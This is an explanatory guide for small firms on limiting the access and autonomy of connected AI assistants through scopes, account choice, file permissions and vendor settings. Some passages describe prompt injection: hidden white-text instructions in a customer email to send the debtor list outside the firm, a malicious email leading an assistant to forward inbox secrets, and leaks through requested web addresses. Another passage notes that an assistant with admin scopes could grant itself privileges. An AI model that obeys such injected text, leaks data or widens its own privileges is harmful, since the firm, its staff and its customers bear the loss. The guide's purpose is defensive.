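# Least-privilege access and reversible action limits for AI assistants in small and mid-sized firms

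## What least privilege and reversible limits mean for a connected assistant

An AI assistant is a language-model product that can read a firm's data and act in its software, on request or on a schedule. Firms now connect assistants to email, shared files, calendars, customer records and accounts, often by accepting whatever permissions the vendor proposes. This can easily give an assistant more access than its work requires, and some of the actions it can then take, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, cannot be undone.

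Two ideas help limit what a connected assistant can do. Least privilege means that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. The principle is about fifty years old and comes from the design of shared computers. Reversible action limits mean that the firm lets the assistant act unsupervised only where the firm could undo the result. A large company can give both problems to a security team, but a firm of 5 to 250 people usually has to work them out with whoever looks after its computers.

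### One request, from the user to the ledger

Suppose the bookkeeper at a building-supplies firm types "chase the overdue invoices" into an assistant. The instruction doesn't specify how late an invoice must be, what to do if a customer disputes the bill, or whether to send reminders or only draft them. The model at the core of the assistant has to fill these gaps. It can produce only text, so it can't open the ledger itself. Instead, it writes a structured request, such as "list unpaid invoices due before 1 October", choosing from the operations that the surrounding software offers. Each such request from the assistant to a connected service is a tool call. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. Chasing six invoices might take thirty tool calls.

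Each call goes through a connector, which links the assistant to another service (some vendors say "app" or "plugin"). Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets assistants discover and call other services' tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

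The accounting service accepts a call only if it comes with a valid access token. The service issued this token to the connector when the bookkeeper clicked "Allow", perhaps months ago. The token works until it expires or someone revokes it, and it carries scopes, which are named permissions such as read-only access to mail. The service checks the token and its scopes, but it never receives the instruction "chase the overdue invoices", so it cannot distinguish a call that serves the bookkeeper's purpose from one that does not. If the token covers credit notes, a call to issue a credit note goes through.

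Email works much the same way, through a separate connector and token. The assistant searches for and reads earlier correspondence with each late payer, writes a reminder and, if its tools and scopes allow, sends it.

When a connected assistant acts, the person who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the token and the service that carried out the call are all separate. Surapani and colleagues argue that this separation strains older security rules, and that the firm should check permission at each tool call, when it can ask whose authority the assistant is using and for what task. They count reading as a tool call like any other. The firm's main concern is the assistant's effective authority, which is everything it can do once the account, the scopes and the permissions on individual files combine. The bookkeeper, who thinks of the assistant as a tool for chasing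 invoices, may have only a faint idea of what else it can do.

### The principle of 1975

In its classic wording, least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The wording comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, which sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page containing most of these principles in *CSE 127*, a set of university lecture slides.

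Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, though most discussion of assistants now concerns attackers. An assistant that misreads a request cannot delete invoices if it has no permission to delete them. They also argued that when fewer programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to examine if somebody misuses it, which suits a firm without security staff.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an assistant because its job changes with each request. A payroll program has one job, so its designer can work out in advance what access it needs. An assistant might need unpaid invoices at nine o'clock and only the holiday calendar at ten. If a firm sets access once to cover every job anyone might request, most of that access is unnecessary during any particular job.

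Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the assistant starts with no access and someone must justify each grant. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the principle to E. Glaser in 1965, state it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the firm forgets to grant the assistant access to the ledger, the bookkeeper will soon complain. But if the assistant starts with full access and the firm forgets to exclude the payroll folder, nobody has cause to notice in normal use because everything still works.

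Complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, requires a system to check authority on every access to every object. They were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An access token is close to such a remembered result. The service checks the token on every call, but the decision to grant access dates from the day someone clicked "Allow", and the bookkeeper may have changed roles since.

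### The confused deputy

Narrow access matters partly because an assistant can end up acting for someone other than its user. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, the classic account of how this happens with a program, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

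Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler its extra licence. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's rights, because it had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a separate, unforgeable permission for each file, which would both identify the file and grant the right to write to it.

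An assistant chasing invoices holds the bookkeeper's authority through its tokens, and it reads text from anyone who can email the firm. Suppose a late payer's message contains an instruction in white type to send the full list of debtors to an outside address. Hiding instructions in content the assistant reads is called prompt injection, and the assistant may follow them as if its user had given them. Surapani and colleagues point out that the inbox is both something the firm wants to protect and a source of hostile instructions.

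Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent exists for language models. A model receives the user's request and the customer's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Vendors can train it to favour the user's instructions, or mark the email as data, which lowers the odds of a successful attack but does not create a boundary between instructions and data. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike Hardy's compiler, which could be repaired.

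He recommends assuming that the attacker can use every tool the assistant has, and putting the limits in ordinary software outside the model. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, this means an assistant reading a customer's email could do only what the customer could do. It could not open the ledger, which it also needs for chasing invoices. A firm can partly follow the rule by splitting the work so that the step that reads customers' email cannot send anything.

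The size of the danger is disputed. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first again in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP concedes that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking used recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop such attacks, so few reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. Either way, it offers a small firm limited reassurance. If OWASP is right, the count is low partly because of defenders the firm does not employ. And even if attacks are rare, narrow access is worthwhile as protection against ordinary mistakes.

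### Too much functionality, permission or autonomy

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the condition that lets a confused or mistaken model cause damage. It rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and the 2026 edition keeps these three root causes.

OWASP illustrates excess functionality, permission and autonomy with a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. Its developer picked a connector that can also send messages, and a malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would have stopped the theft. A connector that can only read mail would have removed the excess functionality, a token with a read-only scope would have removed the excess permission, and requiring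 the user to review each draft and press "send" would have removed the excess autonomy.

Functionality is the set of tools the connector offers the model, while permission is what the service will accept from the token. If an administrator hides the "delete" tool but the token still covers deletion, anything else that obtains the token can use it to delete, including a later version of the same connector with the tool restored. It is better to restrict both, but if the firm can restrict only one, permission is the better choice because the service enforces it whatever the model or the connector does.

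Least privilege limits an assistant's functionality and permissions but does much less to limit its autonomy. If the bookkeeper's assistant needs to send mail, its least set of privileges includes sending mail to anyone at any hour. A separate rule has to govern when it may send mail on its own.

### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of actions, with their limits, that a firm lets an assistant take without asking first. For invoice chasing, it might include reading unpaid invoices and correspondence with those customers, saving up to thirty draft reminders a day, and tagging each invoice as "reminder drafted". The assistant must either forgo any other action or stop at an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses it.

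The envelope is reversible if every change the assistant can make inside it is restorable, meaning that the firm itself can put back the prior state before any outsider has seen or acted on the change. Drafts and tags meet this test. Sending the reminder does not, because the firm can't take it back once the customer has read it, and this will frustrate a bookkeeper who wanted the assistant to send reminders. A firm may extend the envelope to some compensable actions, which can't be undone but can be offset at a known, bounded cost, such as a refund. Irreversible actions, which the firm can neither undo nor offset, stay outside.

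The definition includes limits on quantity because the number of changes affects whether a firm can undo them. One person can correct twenty wrongly edited customer records in an afternoon, but would struggle to correct twenty thousand alongside other work. OWASP similarly recommends rate limits because they give people time to notice a problem, though it classes them as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent it.

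Where the limits are enforced also matters. The model reads an instruction such as "never send without asking" as text, as it does an email, so instructions injected into an email could override it. OWASP advises having the downstream service, rather than the model, decide which actions are allowed. Likewise, an approval prompt protects the firm only if the software refuses to proceed without an answer.

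A firm that makes its assistant read-only still needs least privilege, because reading is enough for a leak. One of OWASP's examples is a connector that is meant to read the current user's documents but logs in with an account that can see everyone's. A junior employee could then ask about pay and receive the directors' salaries without any file being changed. A read-only assistant that can also open web addresses can leak text to outsiders by including it in the address it requests. Version history and recycle bins cannot undo a disclosure, so the only protection is least privilege, which here means keeping the salaries out of the assistant's reach.

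The shortcut of read-only access also rules out work that was never very dangerous. An assistant that can write only drafts and tags, under a daily cap and in a system that keeps earlier versions, can make a fair number of mistakes that take no more than a tedious morning to fix. The risk depends less on whether the assistant can write than on where it can write, how often, and who sees the result before somebody checks it.

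### What is different in a small firm

AI use is growing among firms of every size, though smaller firms trail. *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) cites Eurostat figures showing that 19.95% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year before. In Ireland, the Central Statistics Office found that 17.2% of small enterprises, 28.6% of medium ones and 57.7% of large ones used AI in 2025. The UK's Office for National Statistics reports that the share of businesses with ten or more employees using at least one AI technology almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026.

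These figures count AI use in general, so they are little help in estimating the use of assistants that hold an access token for a mailbox. Data mining was the most common use in the Irish survey, at 10.8% of enterprises, ahead of language generation at 9.3% and automating workflows or assisting decisions at 6.2%. The EU and UK figures also leave out firms with fewer than ten people.

Security is harder to measure. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, compared with 65% of medium and 69% of large businesses. Smaller firms may attract fewer attacks or detect fewer, and a survey of what firms report cannot distinguish between these explanations. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages, affected 38% of UK businesses, according to *Cyber Security Breaches Survey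 2025/26*, a digest of the same survey for firms in Northern Ireland. Many firms therefore commonly receive hostile text in their inboxes before any assistant starts reading it.

None of these percentages measure how many firms have security staff, so they are only indirect evidence that small firms have nobody in that role. According to the Northern Irish digest, 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had cyber security measures, presumably for the AI itself. The vendor of an assistant is an immediate supplier, and only one business in ten reviewed the risks from its immediate suppliers, according to *Government publish the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026* by the trade association techUK.

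The roles inside such a firm matter more than any of these numbers. In assigning authority, Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user, who makes requests, from the operator, who configures the assistant and may forbid what the user asks for. In a twelve-person firm, the owner is often both, as well as the administrator of the email system. When the owner clicks "Allow", the connector may receive a token issued under the most powerful account in the business, with no second person to object. File sharing also tends to be loose, because twelve people who trust each other see little point in locking folders. That habit becomes riskier when an assistant can search all of those folders in seconds.

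David C recommends logging enough of a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to spot suspicious activity, and watching for failed calls in particular, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. This is good advice for an organisation with someone to monitor the logs, but a firm without anyone to do so will miss both the failed attempts and the successful one, and has to rely on limits it set beforehand.

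## How an assistant's access is built up: accounts, scopes and file permissions

An assistant's effective authority is what remains after several separate checks, and in a small firm different people usually set those checks at different times. The connector's vendor chose the scopes. Years of file sharing settled what the connected account can open. The assistant's own settings may still be as the vendor shipped them. A short formula shows how they combine:

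E = S ∩ U ∩ A ∩ C

An assistant's effective authority is E = S ∩ U ∩ A ∩ C. Each letter stands for a set of operations on particular items, such as "read the March ledger" or "delete the March ledger". S is what the token's scopes cover. U is what the connected account may do in the source service, meaning the email, file or accounting service that holds the data. A is the actions enabled in the assistant, and C is the content its settings let it reach. The symbol ∩ (intersection) means that the assistant can perform only the operations that appear in all four sets.

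The S ∩ U part describes fairly literally how Microsoft's file services work, both SharePoint for shared files and OneDrive for personal ones. According to Microsoft, when an app acts for a signed-in user, these services calculate the app's permissions and the user's permissions and then intersect them. The app can't exceed the user's rights, and the user can't use the app to do anything outside its scopes. The other two layers belong to the assistant. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, a guide for organisations that use ChatGPT, treats scopes and action settings as separate checks. Approving a scope at Microsoft does not switch on an action in ChatGPT, and changing ChatGPT's policy on future actions does not withdraw the consent given at Microsoft.

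The source service doesn't apply A or C, so a thief who holds the token faces S ∩ U alone.

The formula does not include approval prompts. Administrators can set ChatGPT to ask before every action, ask only before changes, or approve actions it rates as low-risk by itself. For some apps, they can turn the prompts off. These settings divide E into a part the assistant can use automatically and a part it must ask about, but they don't make E smaller, and a distracted user can still approve anything in the second part.

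The formula also covers only one connector at a time. An assistant with several connectors can do whatever any of them allows, and it can chain them. With a read-only file connector and an email connector that can send messages, for example, it can read a contract and email the contents outside the firm.

### Whose account the connector uses

Clicking "Allow" determines the account as well as the scopes, because the token acts for whichever account was signed in. In the simplest arrangement, each employee connects their own account. The assistant can then reach what that employee can reach, so two colleagues who ask it the same question may get different answers. The source service's log will normally record the assistant's actions under the employee's name. Unless the service also records which app made the call, the log won't show whether a file was deleted by the bookkeeper or by the bookkeeper's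 assistant.

A connection is riskier when it is shared, as when someone builds an assistant for a team, connects it through their own account and publishes it to colleagues. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), which covers its Enterprise and Edu plans, explains why this happens in Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in, so the agent generally uses a connection that belongs to the agent or its builder. Suppose the finance director builds such an agent to answer questions about supplier invoices. A warehouse trainee who can post in the channel can then question an assistant that reads with the finance director's rights, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The accounting service's log would list the requests under the finance director's name. OpenAI's own logs record each connector call and how the connector was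 authorised, which could help the firm work out what happened, provided its plan includes those logs and someone checks them.

The firm can instead create a separate account for the assistant. The account starts with no access, and the firm shares folders with it one by one, as it might for a temp. The assistant's actions are then logged separately from those of staff, though the log won't show which member of staff made the request. Everyone who can use the assistant can reach everything its account can, so the account should have access only to material that all of them may see.

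Some vendors' "separate account" has no user behind it. Microsoft calls this app-only access, in contrast to delegated access, where the app acts for a signed-in person. With app-only access, no user's permissions narrow what the app can reach, so the scope alone sets the limit in the source service. For example, the delegated form of Microsoft's Files.Read.All scope lets an app read the files that the signed-in user can already open, while the app-only form lets it read any file in the organisation. Only senior administrators can consent to app-only permissions, but in a twelve-person firm that administrator is likely to be the owner, who may have little time to review the request.

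Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, bounded by what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions, and none of these identities meets them on its own. For a small firm the employee's own account is usually the best starting point, because it cannot give anyone access they did not already have. A separate account suits jobs that run on a schedule for several people.

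The worst choice is the owner's administrator account, because it makes U as large as it can be. Even if an administrator can't open every file at first, the account can usually grant itself the missing access. A delegated scope can pass that power to the assistant. For example, Microsoft's RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory scope lets an app change who holds which administrative role, and Microsoft warns that such permissions allow an app to grant itself further privileges. This scope would do little under a clerk's sign-in, since the clerk can't change anyone's role, but it works under the owner's. Microsoft blocks some high-risk permissions for identities registered specifically as AI agents, but that rule doesn't cover an assistant connected as an ordinary app.

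Owners often end up in this position because they treat two steps as one. An administrator may have to approve a connector for the organisation, which determines S. Connecting an account comes later, determines U, and doesn't require an administrator. An owner can approve the connector with the administrator account, sign out, and then connect the everyday account that holds the owner's own mail.

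### Mail: reading, drafting and sending

Most scope names are short descriptions of the access they grant. Microsoft's give the resource, the operation and then any constraint, so Files.Read.All grants read-only access to all available files. If the name has no constraint, the scope by default covers only data that the signed-in user owns.

For mail, the scopes that matter most to the bookkeeper's assistant are these:

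| Scope | Read existing mail | Write drafts | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.readonly | yes | no | no |
| Gmail: gmail.compose | no | yes | yes |
| Gmail: gmail.send | no | no | yes |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | yes | yes | yes |
| Outlook: Mail.Read | yes | no | no |
| Outlook: Mail.ReadWrite | yes | yes | no |
| Outlook: Mail.Send | no | no | yes |

The operating envelope for chasing invoices let the assistant save draft reminders but not send them. In Outlook, a firm can enforce this by giving the assistant a token with the Mail.ReadWrite scope but not Mail.Send. Mail.ReadWrite lets the assistant save drafts but, according to Microsoft's description, does not include permission to send mail.

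Gmail has no drafts-only scope. Google describes gmail.compose as "Manage drafts and send emails", and every other scope on its list that covers drafts also covers sending. A firm on Gmail can still switch off the send action in the assistant, if the product allows it, but that restriction depends on layer A, and someone with a stolen token could still send email. To have Google itself enforce the restriction, the firm would have to grant gmail.readonly alone and have the bookkeeper copy each reminder out of the chat window, which is tedious.

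Mail.ReadWrite also lets an app delete mail. Until 31 December 2026, it lets an app rewrite messages the user has already received, which could be a problem for a firm in a dispute over what a customer agreed to. From that date, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), an app will need a further permission, with an administrator's consent, to change the subject, body or recipients of anything but a draft. Gmail's gmail.modify scope doesn't let an app permanently delete a message without going through the trash. Google tells developers to request full mailbox access only if their app needs to delete messages permanently without using the trash, so a connector that requests full access needs a good explanation.

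Google also classes its scopes as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted, which determines how closely it vets the developer. It rates gmail.send as sensitive and gmail.readonly as restricted, the stricter class. These classes may reasonably reflect how much personal data the developer receives, but they don't rank scopes by how easily a firm can undo the actions they allow.

Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email, but this helps only if the connector requests them separately. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook*, the documentation for one such connector, lists eight scopes that the connector requests together, including Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send and access to mailboxes that colleagues share with the user. A bookkeeper who wants the assistant only to draft emails therefore also gives it permission to send them. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* gives a purpose for each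 permission and claims that no narrower alternative exists. This is the vendor's own account, but a buyer can check it against Microsoft's list of permissions in a few minutes. A vendor that has no such explanation may never have checked whether narrower permissions would be enough.

### Files: the whole drive, a site or a single file

An app can request broad or narrow access to a user's files in Google Drive. The drive.readonly scope lets it see and download all of them, and the drive scope also lets it edit and delete them. Google recommends the narrower drive.file scope, which it describes as covering "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app". Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad access if their features only upload, download or delete specific files.

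An assistant limited to drive.file would be nearly useless for requests such as "find the contract with the roofing supplier", because it can't search files that nobody has opened with it yet. Firms should therefore expect vendors to request whole-drive scopes for search, but whole-drive write access is harder to justify. A connector that combined drive.readonly with drive.file could search the whole drive while changing only the files people had used with it, which would cover most of what a small firm wants from an assistant.

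Microsoft's delegated scope Files.Read lets an app read the files in the user's own OneDrive, and Files.Read.All adds those that Microsoft describes as shared with the user. Its "Selected" scopes are narrower and limit an app to particular sites, lists, folders or files. With most scopes the app gains access as soon as someone consents, but consent to a Selected scope gives no access by itself. An administrator must consent to the scope, someone must then grant the app a role such as "read" or "write" on a named site or file, and the app must present a token containing the scope. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026), a primer for administrators, notes that a grant on a folder covers all the files inside it, so the firm doesn't have to list them.

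This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked for, but a small firm would find it considerably harder to set up. Microsoft's instructions make the grant through a programming call. The consent rules also seem to favour broad access. The per-file scope always needs an administrator's consent, while Microsoft lists delegated Files.Read.All as not needing it, although a firm can set a stricter policy. An employee would therefore need an administrator to give an assistant access to one file, but might not need one to give it access to every file they can open.

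The connector must also support the narrow scope. In Fivetran's *SharePoint*, a support thread about a connector that copies business data between systems, a customer reported that per-file access worked when he called Microsoft's interface directly but failed when he tried to set it up in Fivetran. The company replied that the connector did not support per-file access. Fivetran's product is not an AI assistant, and one thread isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, but a firm can ask a vendor before buying which Selected scopes its connector accepts.

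### Files that everyone can open

If the scope covers everything the user can open, the assistant's access is limited only by the user's own permissions, which in an old firm are usually broader than anyone remembers. According to Microsoft's overview of its permissions, a user has access to a file if somebody shared it with them directly or with a team or group they belong to. Suppose someone opened the "Office" folder to the whole company in 2019 to circulate a holiday rota, and a manager later saved a salary review there. Every employee has had access to the review ever since, but nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to browse that folder.

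A pay review may be protected mainly by the effort of finding it. An assistant that can read the file removes that protection, because someone can ask "what do we pay drivers?" instead of browsing for it.

A firm can start looking for such files before it connects anything, without special software. Someone signs in as an ordinary employee, ideally a recent joiner with few group memberships, and searches the file service for words such as "salary", "bonus", "passport", "disciplinary", "bank details" and "password". If the search returns a file this employee shouldn't see, the assistant could find it too. Next, whoever looks after the computers lists the groups that contain everybody and checks which folders those groups can open, starting with payroll, personnel, the directors' papers and whatever former staff left behind. To fix the permissions, the firm replaces the company-wide group with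 a named one, deletes old sharing links, and runs the same searches again from the same account.

An afternoon of these searches will find the worst cases but miss others. A scanned passport may contain no searchable text. A file shared through a link that anyone in the company can open may not appear in the results until a person has used the link, but an assistant could still find that link in an email.

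Fixing a folder's permissions is more reliable than blocking the folder in the assistant, because the available controls are often too coarse. OpenAI's limits for Google Drive allow or block whole shared drives, with a separate switch for the user's own files, and cannot exclude a folder or a single document. Its rules for Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service, do not apply to ordinary one-to-one or group chats. Its filter for Outlook can exclude messages by sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that a firm attaches to its content, but does not separately check the labels inside attached files. Smaller plans may lack these controls. Even a perfect filter would keep the salary review from only one assistant, while repairing the folder's permissions also protects it from the next assistant, anyone using a stolen token, and curious colleagues.

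### Counting one employee's access

Some invented figures show how the layers interact. The building-supplies firm keeps 60,000 files in SharePoint. The bookkeeper can read, edit and delete 22,000 of them, including 12,000 that are accessible only because of old company-wide sharing. The assistant's connector has a delegated scope to read and write every file the user can open. All the connector's actions are enabled, and no content limits apply. If we count each action on each file as one operation and ignore the creation of new files, E is 3 × 22,000 = 66,000.

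The firm now narrows the assistant's access one layer at a time. It removes old sharing permissions, limits the token to the finance and customer sites, switches off the delete action, and excludes files labelled "Confidential". The two sites hold 4,000 of the bookkeeper's remaining files, and 500 of those have that label.

| After this change | Files in the assistant's reach | Actions | E | Token alone (S ∩ U) |
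|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | read, edit, delete | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Old sharing removed (U) | 10,000 | read, edit, delete | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Token limited to two sites (S) | 4,000 | read, edit, delete | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Delete switched off (A) | 4,000 | read, edit | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Labelled files excluded (C) | 3,500 | read, edit | 7,000 | 12,000 |

E falls by almost 90%. The last two changes reduce what the assistant can do but don't change the final column, so someone with the token could still delete all 4,000 files and read the 500 confidential ones. If the firm then requires approval for every edit, the assistant can perform 3,500 operations automatically and needs approval for the other 3,500, and E is still 7,000.

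If the connector doesn't support Selected scopes, the firm can reach the same E by setting the assistant's content limits to the same two sites. The result looks identical on the settings screen, but the token alone would allow 30,000 operations instead of 12,000. Two firms whose assistants have the same E can therefore face quite different losses if a token is stolen.

The reduction from each layer depends on the order of the steps. Switching off deletion removes 4,000 operations in the table, but would have removed 22,000 if the firm had done it first. The count also gives reading the salary review the same weight as reading the holiday rota, so it measures exposure only roughly. The remaining 7,000 operations are still far more than the job requires, since chasing six invoices might involve forty files. To close that gap, the firm would need to narrow access for each task.

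### Consent for the whole firm, and tokens that last

Although the table assumes that the firm can adjust each layer when it likes, S is often hard to adjust because permissions can be bundled into one consent request. When a firm connects ChatGPT to Microsoft services, for example, an administrator in ChatGPT reviews a request that may combine several Microsoft apps, with each permission listed beside the actions that depend on it. Another administrator, or the same person in a small firm, then confirms the request in Microsoft Entra, the service that manages a firm's accounts and consents. OpenAI notes that this confirmation screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so the administrator must accept the whole request or cancel it.

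It is therefore best to trim the request before it reaches Entra. The administrator can leave out optional permissions, but a required permission stays in the request while any selected action depends on it, including an action in a different Microsoft app. A firm that wants to withhold Mail.Send must first find and disable every action that sends mail. The review can also include permissions for actions marked "Upcoming", which do not exist yet, and approving those permissions extends S for features nobody has tried.

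Consent of this kind applies to the whole organisation, but with delegated access each employee must still connect an account before the assistant can open their mailbox. Even if only the bookkeeper needs to write drafts, everyone else who connects may get a token with the same permission. Action settings can stop them from using it within ChatGPT, but S again stays as wide as before.

Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes a more selective arrangement for its assistant, Claude. An administrator sets each connector's scopes centrally and can narrow them for particular roles. The feature is in beta and works through the firm's identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins. At launch, the provider must be Okta, and the connectors cover products such as Asana and Figma but not Gmail or Outlook. Few twelve-person firms use Okta, so for now the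 feature mostly shows that finer consent is possible.

Access can also last longer than the work requires. An access token expires, often quite soon, but many connectors can renew it. With Microsoft accounts, the connector requests a scope called offline_access to get a refresh token, a second credential that obtains new access tokens without another sign-in. Microsoft says this lets the app see and update data even when the user isn't using the app. An assistant that runs every Monday needs this. But Microsoft's standard sign-in library for developers requests offline_access by default, so a connector that the bookkeeper used on a single morning in October may well hold it unnecessarily and still have access in March.

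Microsoft has a preview scope that lets an app keep access to a file for several hours after the user selects it, which is roughly what a one-off task needs. But the scope is valid only for a specific type of Office add-on, and Microsoft tells developers not to use it for general access to its services.

Until something similar reaches assistants, somebody has to withdraw old consent by hand at the source service. ChatGPT's "Approved" label records the last approval completed through ChatGPT, so it can be out of date if an administrator has since changed the grant in Entra. For firms on Microsoft, Merill's *Files.SelectedOperations.Selected*, part of a reference site on Microsoft's permissions, points to the command Export-MsIdAppConsentGrantReport, which lists the permissions of every app in the organisation. Running it twice a year, and whenever someone leaves, would turn up connectors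 that nobody remembers approving. With Anthropic's central arrangement, removing a leaver from the identity provider removes their connector access, but a session already under way ends only when its token expires or someone revokes it.

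## What the main products allow by default, and what a small firm's plan can change

The vendor sets the defaults for two of the four layers of an assistant's effective authority, the enabled actions and the content limits. These defaults often depend on the plan. The cheaper plans from OpenAI and Anthropic, ChatGPT Business and Claude Team, mostly have more switched on by default and fewer ways to switch it off than ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise. However, they do keep one of the most useful controls, the ability to switch off write actions for the whole firm.

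Vendors often change or rename these settings, so the date of any description matters. In July 2026, OpenAI labelled ChatGPT's permission settings "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". By 1 September, three of the four labels had changed. An owner using notes from July could easily look for a setting that has since been renamed.

### ChatGPT: which apps and actions start switched on

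ChatGPT Business enables apps, OpenAI's term for connectors, by default, according to OpenAI's guide for administrators as of 12 November 2026. On Enterprise, new apps are generally disabled until an administrator reviews them, though new workspaces start with a selected set enabled. Someone still has to connect an account to the app, but on Business an employee may be able to do that without asking anyone.

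The gap is clearest with Google Drive, where ChatGPT's actions are on by default for Business and off for Enterprise. These actions belong to a single Drive app, into which OpenAI has merged its separate apps for Google's documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes date the Business default to 25 March 2026. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had added write actions to its Google and Microsoft apps but left them disabled until an administrator turned them on. The later note makes no exception for write actions, so a Business administrator should assume that the assistant can edit documents unless the "Manage actions" screen shows otherwise. People who connected Drive before the merger must reconnect to get the new actions, and the firm's Google administrator may have to authorise new scopes first.

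On 27 March, OpenAI also automatically enabled updated Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps for Business and left administrators to review the apps' actions. In April it introduced workspace agents, which carry out repeatable jobs and can run on a schedule. They were on by default for Business at launch but off for Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. But Computer History, which records what a person does in selected Mac apps to give ChatGPT context, is off by default for Business, according to OpenAI.

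A Business administrator can disable an app for the whole workspace and, in many apps, can switch off individual read or write actions. The administrator generally can't give an app to the bookkeeper and withhold it from the warehouse staff, because OpenAI reserves role-specific app access for its Enterprise and Edu (education) plans. Some Business release notes from spring 2026 do mention access by role, so a few features may differ. This limit may not matter much with an accounting app, since the warehouse staff have no login for the ledger. It matters more with Drive, where everyone has an account. If the administrator lets the bookkeeper's assistant edit spreadsheets, the assistants of everyone else who connects Drive can do so too.

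The content limits for Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook are also available only in Enterprise workspaces. A firm on the Business plan that wants to keep ChatGPT out of the payroll folder has to change the folder's permissions in Drive or do without the Drive app. OpenAI doesn't name a plan for its SharePoint limits, which can allow or block whole groups of sites, so a firm that uses SharePoint should check whether its plan includes them. More generally, OpenAI tells owners on its training site that a Business workspace gives them control of fewer workspace-wide settings.

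### When ChatGPT asks first

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, as of 1 September 2026, describes four settings for when ChatGPT asks before it uses an enabled action.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks ChatGPT to change a price list in Drive. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading the file and again before editing it. Under "Allow read actions", it reads the file without asking but asks before the edit. Under "Allow low-risk actions", it makes the edit without asking if it rates the edit as low-risk, and otherwise may ask or refuse. Under "Allow all actions", it makes the edit without asking.

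"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another policy overrides it, so a firm that has never changed the controls probably has this setting. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, editing or deleting a file, changing who can see something, and buying anything. These cover most of what would worry a small firm, but a prompt isn't guaranteed, so an administrator who wants one before every edit needs one of the two stricter settings. The standard workspace-wide menu doesn't include the loosest setting, "Allow all actions", although administrators can choose it for some individual apps. Employees in a managed workspace can't grant an app a lasting "Always allow" from an approval prompt.

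Apps also gain actions after a firm has approved them. On 8 April 2026, for example, OpenAI gave its Outlook apps the ability to send email from a shared mailbox and delete events from shared calendars. Since 20 April, administrators have had a separate "New actions" switch that can enable all new actions, enable only those that read, or disable new actions. Disabling new actions affects only those that OpenAI adds later, so if Drive editing is already on, it stays on until someone switches it off separately. Some apps don't offer the switch.

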